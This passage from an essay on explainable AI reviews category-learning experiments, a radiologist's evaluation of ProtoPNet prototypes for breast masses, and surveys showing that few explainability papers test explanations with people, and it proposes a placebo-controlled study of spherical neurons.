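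The experiments on linear separability also bear on this proposal, because a hyperplane can always divide two convex regions that don't overlap. No hyperplane can separate Levering and colleagues' two categories of shapes, so the categories can't both be convex, yet students learned them more easily than separable ones. This shows that people can learn concepts that aren't convex without much difficulty, but it doesn't refute Gärdenfors, whose proposal concerns natural concepts and not ones that psychologists invent.

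Some latent spaces also seem to have convex classes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports near-perfect separation of ten classes of photographs, as one would expect if each class had its own convex region. But even when a network's classes are convex, its latent space may not match the space in which people perceive similarities.

### Learning a category without knowing the rule

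Someone who learns to classify striped discs may not understand the boundary. Ashby and Waldron (1999) write in *On the nature of implicit categorization* that people who have practised such tasks often respond almost as well as possible, but that none of their participants described the best rule. Many of them said their answers were just a "gut reaction".

This was true of straight boundaries as well as curved ones. For lines of varying length and angle, the best rule might be to answer A if the angle is greater than the length. Ashby and Waldron point out that the two features can't be meaningfully compared because they have different units. A standard neuron makes this kind of comparison whenever it adds weighted measurements of different kinds.

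Ashby and Waldron also tested whether people use boundaries when they classify. Their experiments had only five participants each, all graduate students, who practised over four or five days. In one experiment, the best boundary was strongly curved, but someone who expected bell-shaped categories would have used a straight line. The curve allowed 90% accuracy and the line 83.2%. In the other, the best boundary was straight, and the same expectation would have led to a curved one.

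They concluded that people make no assumptions about a category's shape and do not construct boundaries. Instead, people may remember examples or gradually learn which answer goes with which part of the space. This reversed Maddox and Ashby's 1993 conclusion that boundaries are fundamental to explaining how practised people classify. It also counts against the idea that people pick the closer of two typical examples, since that rule always produces a straight boundary.

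If Ashby and Waldron are right, neither hyperplanes nor curved surfaces are especially likely to match how people think. People may still find a drawing of a sphere easy to use, but this would not be because they already think in terms of such spheres.

Reading an explanation is also a different task from learning from feedback. Someone who reads a classifier's weights or looks at its sphere is given the rule and has to apply it, whereas the participants in these experiments started with examples and often never found the rule. A boundary might be easy to learn but hard to describe, or the reverse. For example, students found the "at least two out of three" category hard to learn, although the rule is easy to apply once stated. Category-learning experiments can therefore suggest which boundaries suit people, but they can't replace a test in which people predict a classifier's answers.

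### A radiologist's view of prototypes

Tests of prototypes are closer to how people use explanations. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained ProtoPNet to distinguish benign from malignant breast masses in X-rays. ProtoPNet compares patches of a picture with learned examples, called prototypes. It had 11 prototypes for benign masses and 18 for malignant ones. A radiologist with 16 years' experience rated the network's prototypes, matches and explanations on scales from one to five.

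| What she judged | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of acceptable quality | 50% | about 88% |
| Satisfactory explanations, by the network's answer | 50% | 89% |

Carloni suggests that malignant masses are easier to characterise than benign ones, because they often have irregular or indistinct edges that a doctor can spot in a single view. To judge a mass benign, a doctor has to examine it in two views and rule out other possibilities. This fits the geometry of spheres, which suit a class with a typical appearance better than one defined by the absence of suspicious features.

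The radiologist also looked at the strongest match in each of 30 test images, and found the patch and the prototype clinically similar in 20 of them. In the other ten, the network had treated the two as close but the radiologist didn't consider them alike. Hoffmann and colleagues had caused similar mismatches in bird photographs with noise and compression, but these occurred in ordinary images.

Her approval is weak evidence that the network was right. Across the test set of 262 images, about a third of the masses that the network called malignant were benign. If the images she saw were typical, she must have found some explanations for wrong answers convincing. She also knew the network's answer when she judged each explanation, so the study measured how plausible the explanations were, not whether they helped her predict the network's answers or catch its mistakes.

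Carloni calls the study preliminary and says it should have included several radiologists with different levels of experience. With only 11 benign prototypes, one changed rating would move the result by nine percentage points. The study also did not test another kind of explanation for comparison, such as the weights of a linear classifier.

More recent work on prototypes still relies heavily on automatic measures. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which prototype networks highlighted the wrong part of an image or used one prototype for unrelated things. They score prototype networks on seven properties that a computer can measure. One is compactness, the size of an explanation, which is supposed to make it intelligible to users. An explanation's size doesn't show whether people understand the prototypes in it, though a short explanation is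 probably easier to read than a long one.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Like many explainable AI methods, spherical neurons lack a test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 of them had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "human feedback" or "user interview".

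Three people then scored each of the 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included some kind of study with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original total. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

The true share of papers with human evaluation is probably well above 0.7%. Suh and colleagues searched for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study with 50 participants". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would bring the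 share to only 7%.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new way to explain models, 56% reported testing whether explanations were faithful, and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures come from a language model that answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked, and errors at that rate could considerably change a figure as small as 11%.

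Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have been inventing methods before deciding what the methods are for. They want papers to define an explanation, state which properties it must have, test it on the task people need it for, and show how people can act on it. Supporters of spheres have made the most progress on stating properties. They have proved what a sphere's weights mean and how those weights change when an object moves, but they have not named a task that spheres should help people do.

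Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 12% had evaluated one with a user study.

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better. The results were mixed when researchers measured understanding objectively, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. Only 25 of the 97 papers used such measures. A survey showing that people prefer spheres would therefore not settle whether spheres help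 them.

The quality of the existing studies varies widely. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies they analysed took place in conditions unlike those real users face. Most also didn't compare the explanation with a baseline or a placebo, an explanation that looks informative but isn't.

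An experiment on spheres could easily include a placebo group. One group could see the spheres that a geometric neuron learned, and the placebo group could see spheres of the same sizes with random centres. If both groups predicted the network's answers equally well, the learned centres would not have helped. A third group could see the same neuron with its radii divided differently among its spheres, which changes the drawing but not the network's answers. If this group's predictions differed from the first group's, people would be relying on an arbitrary part of the picture.
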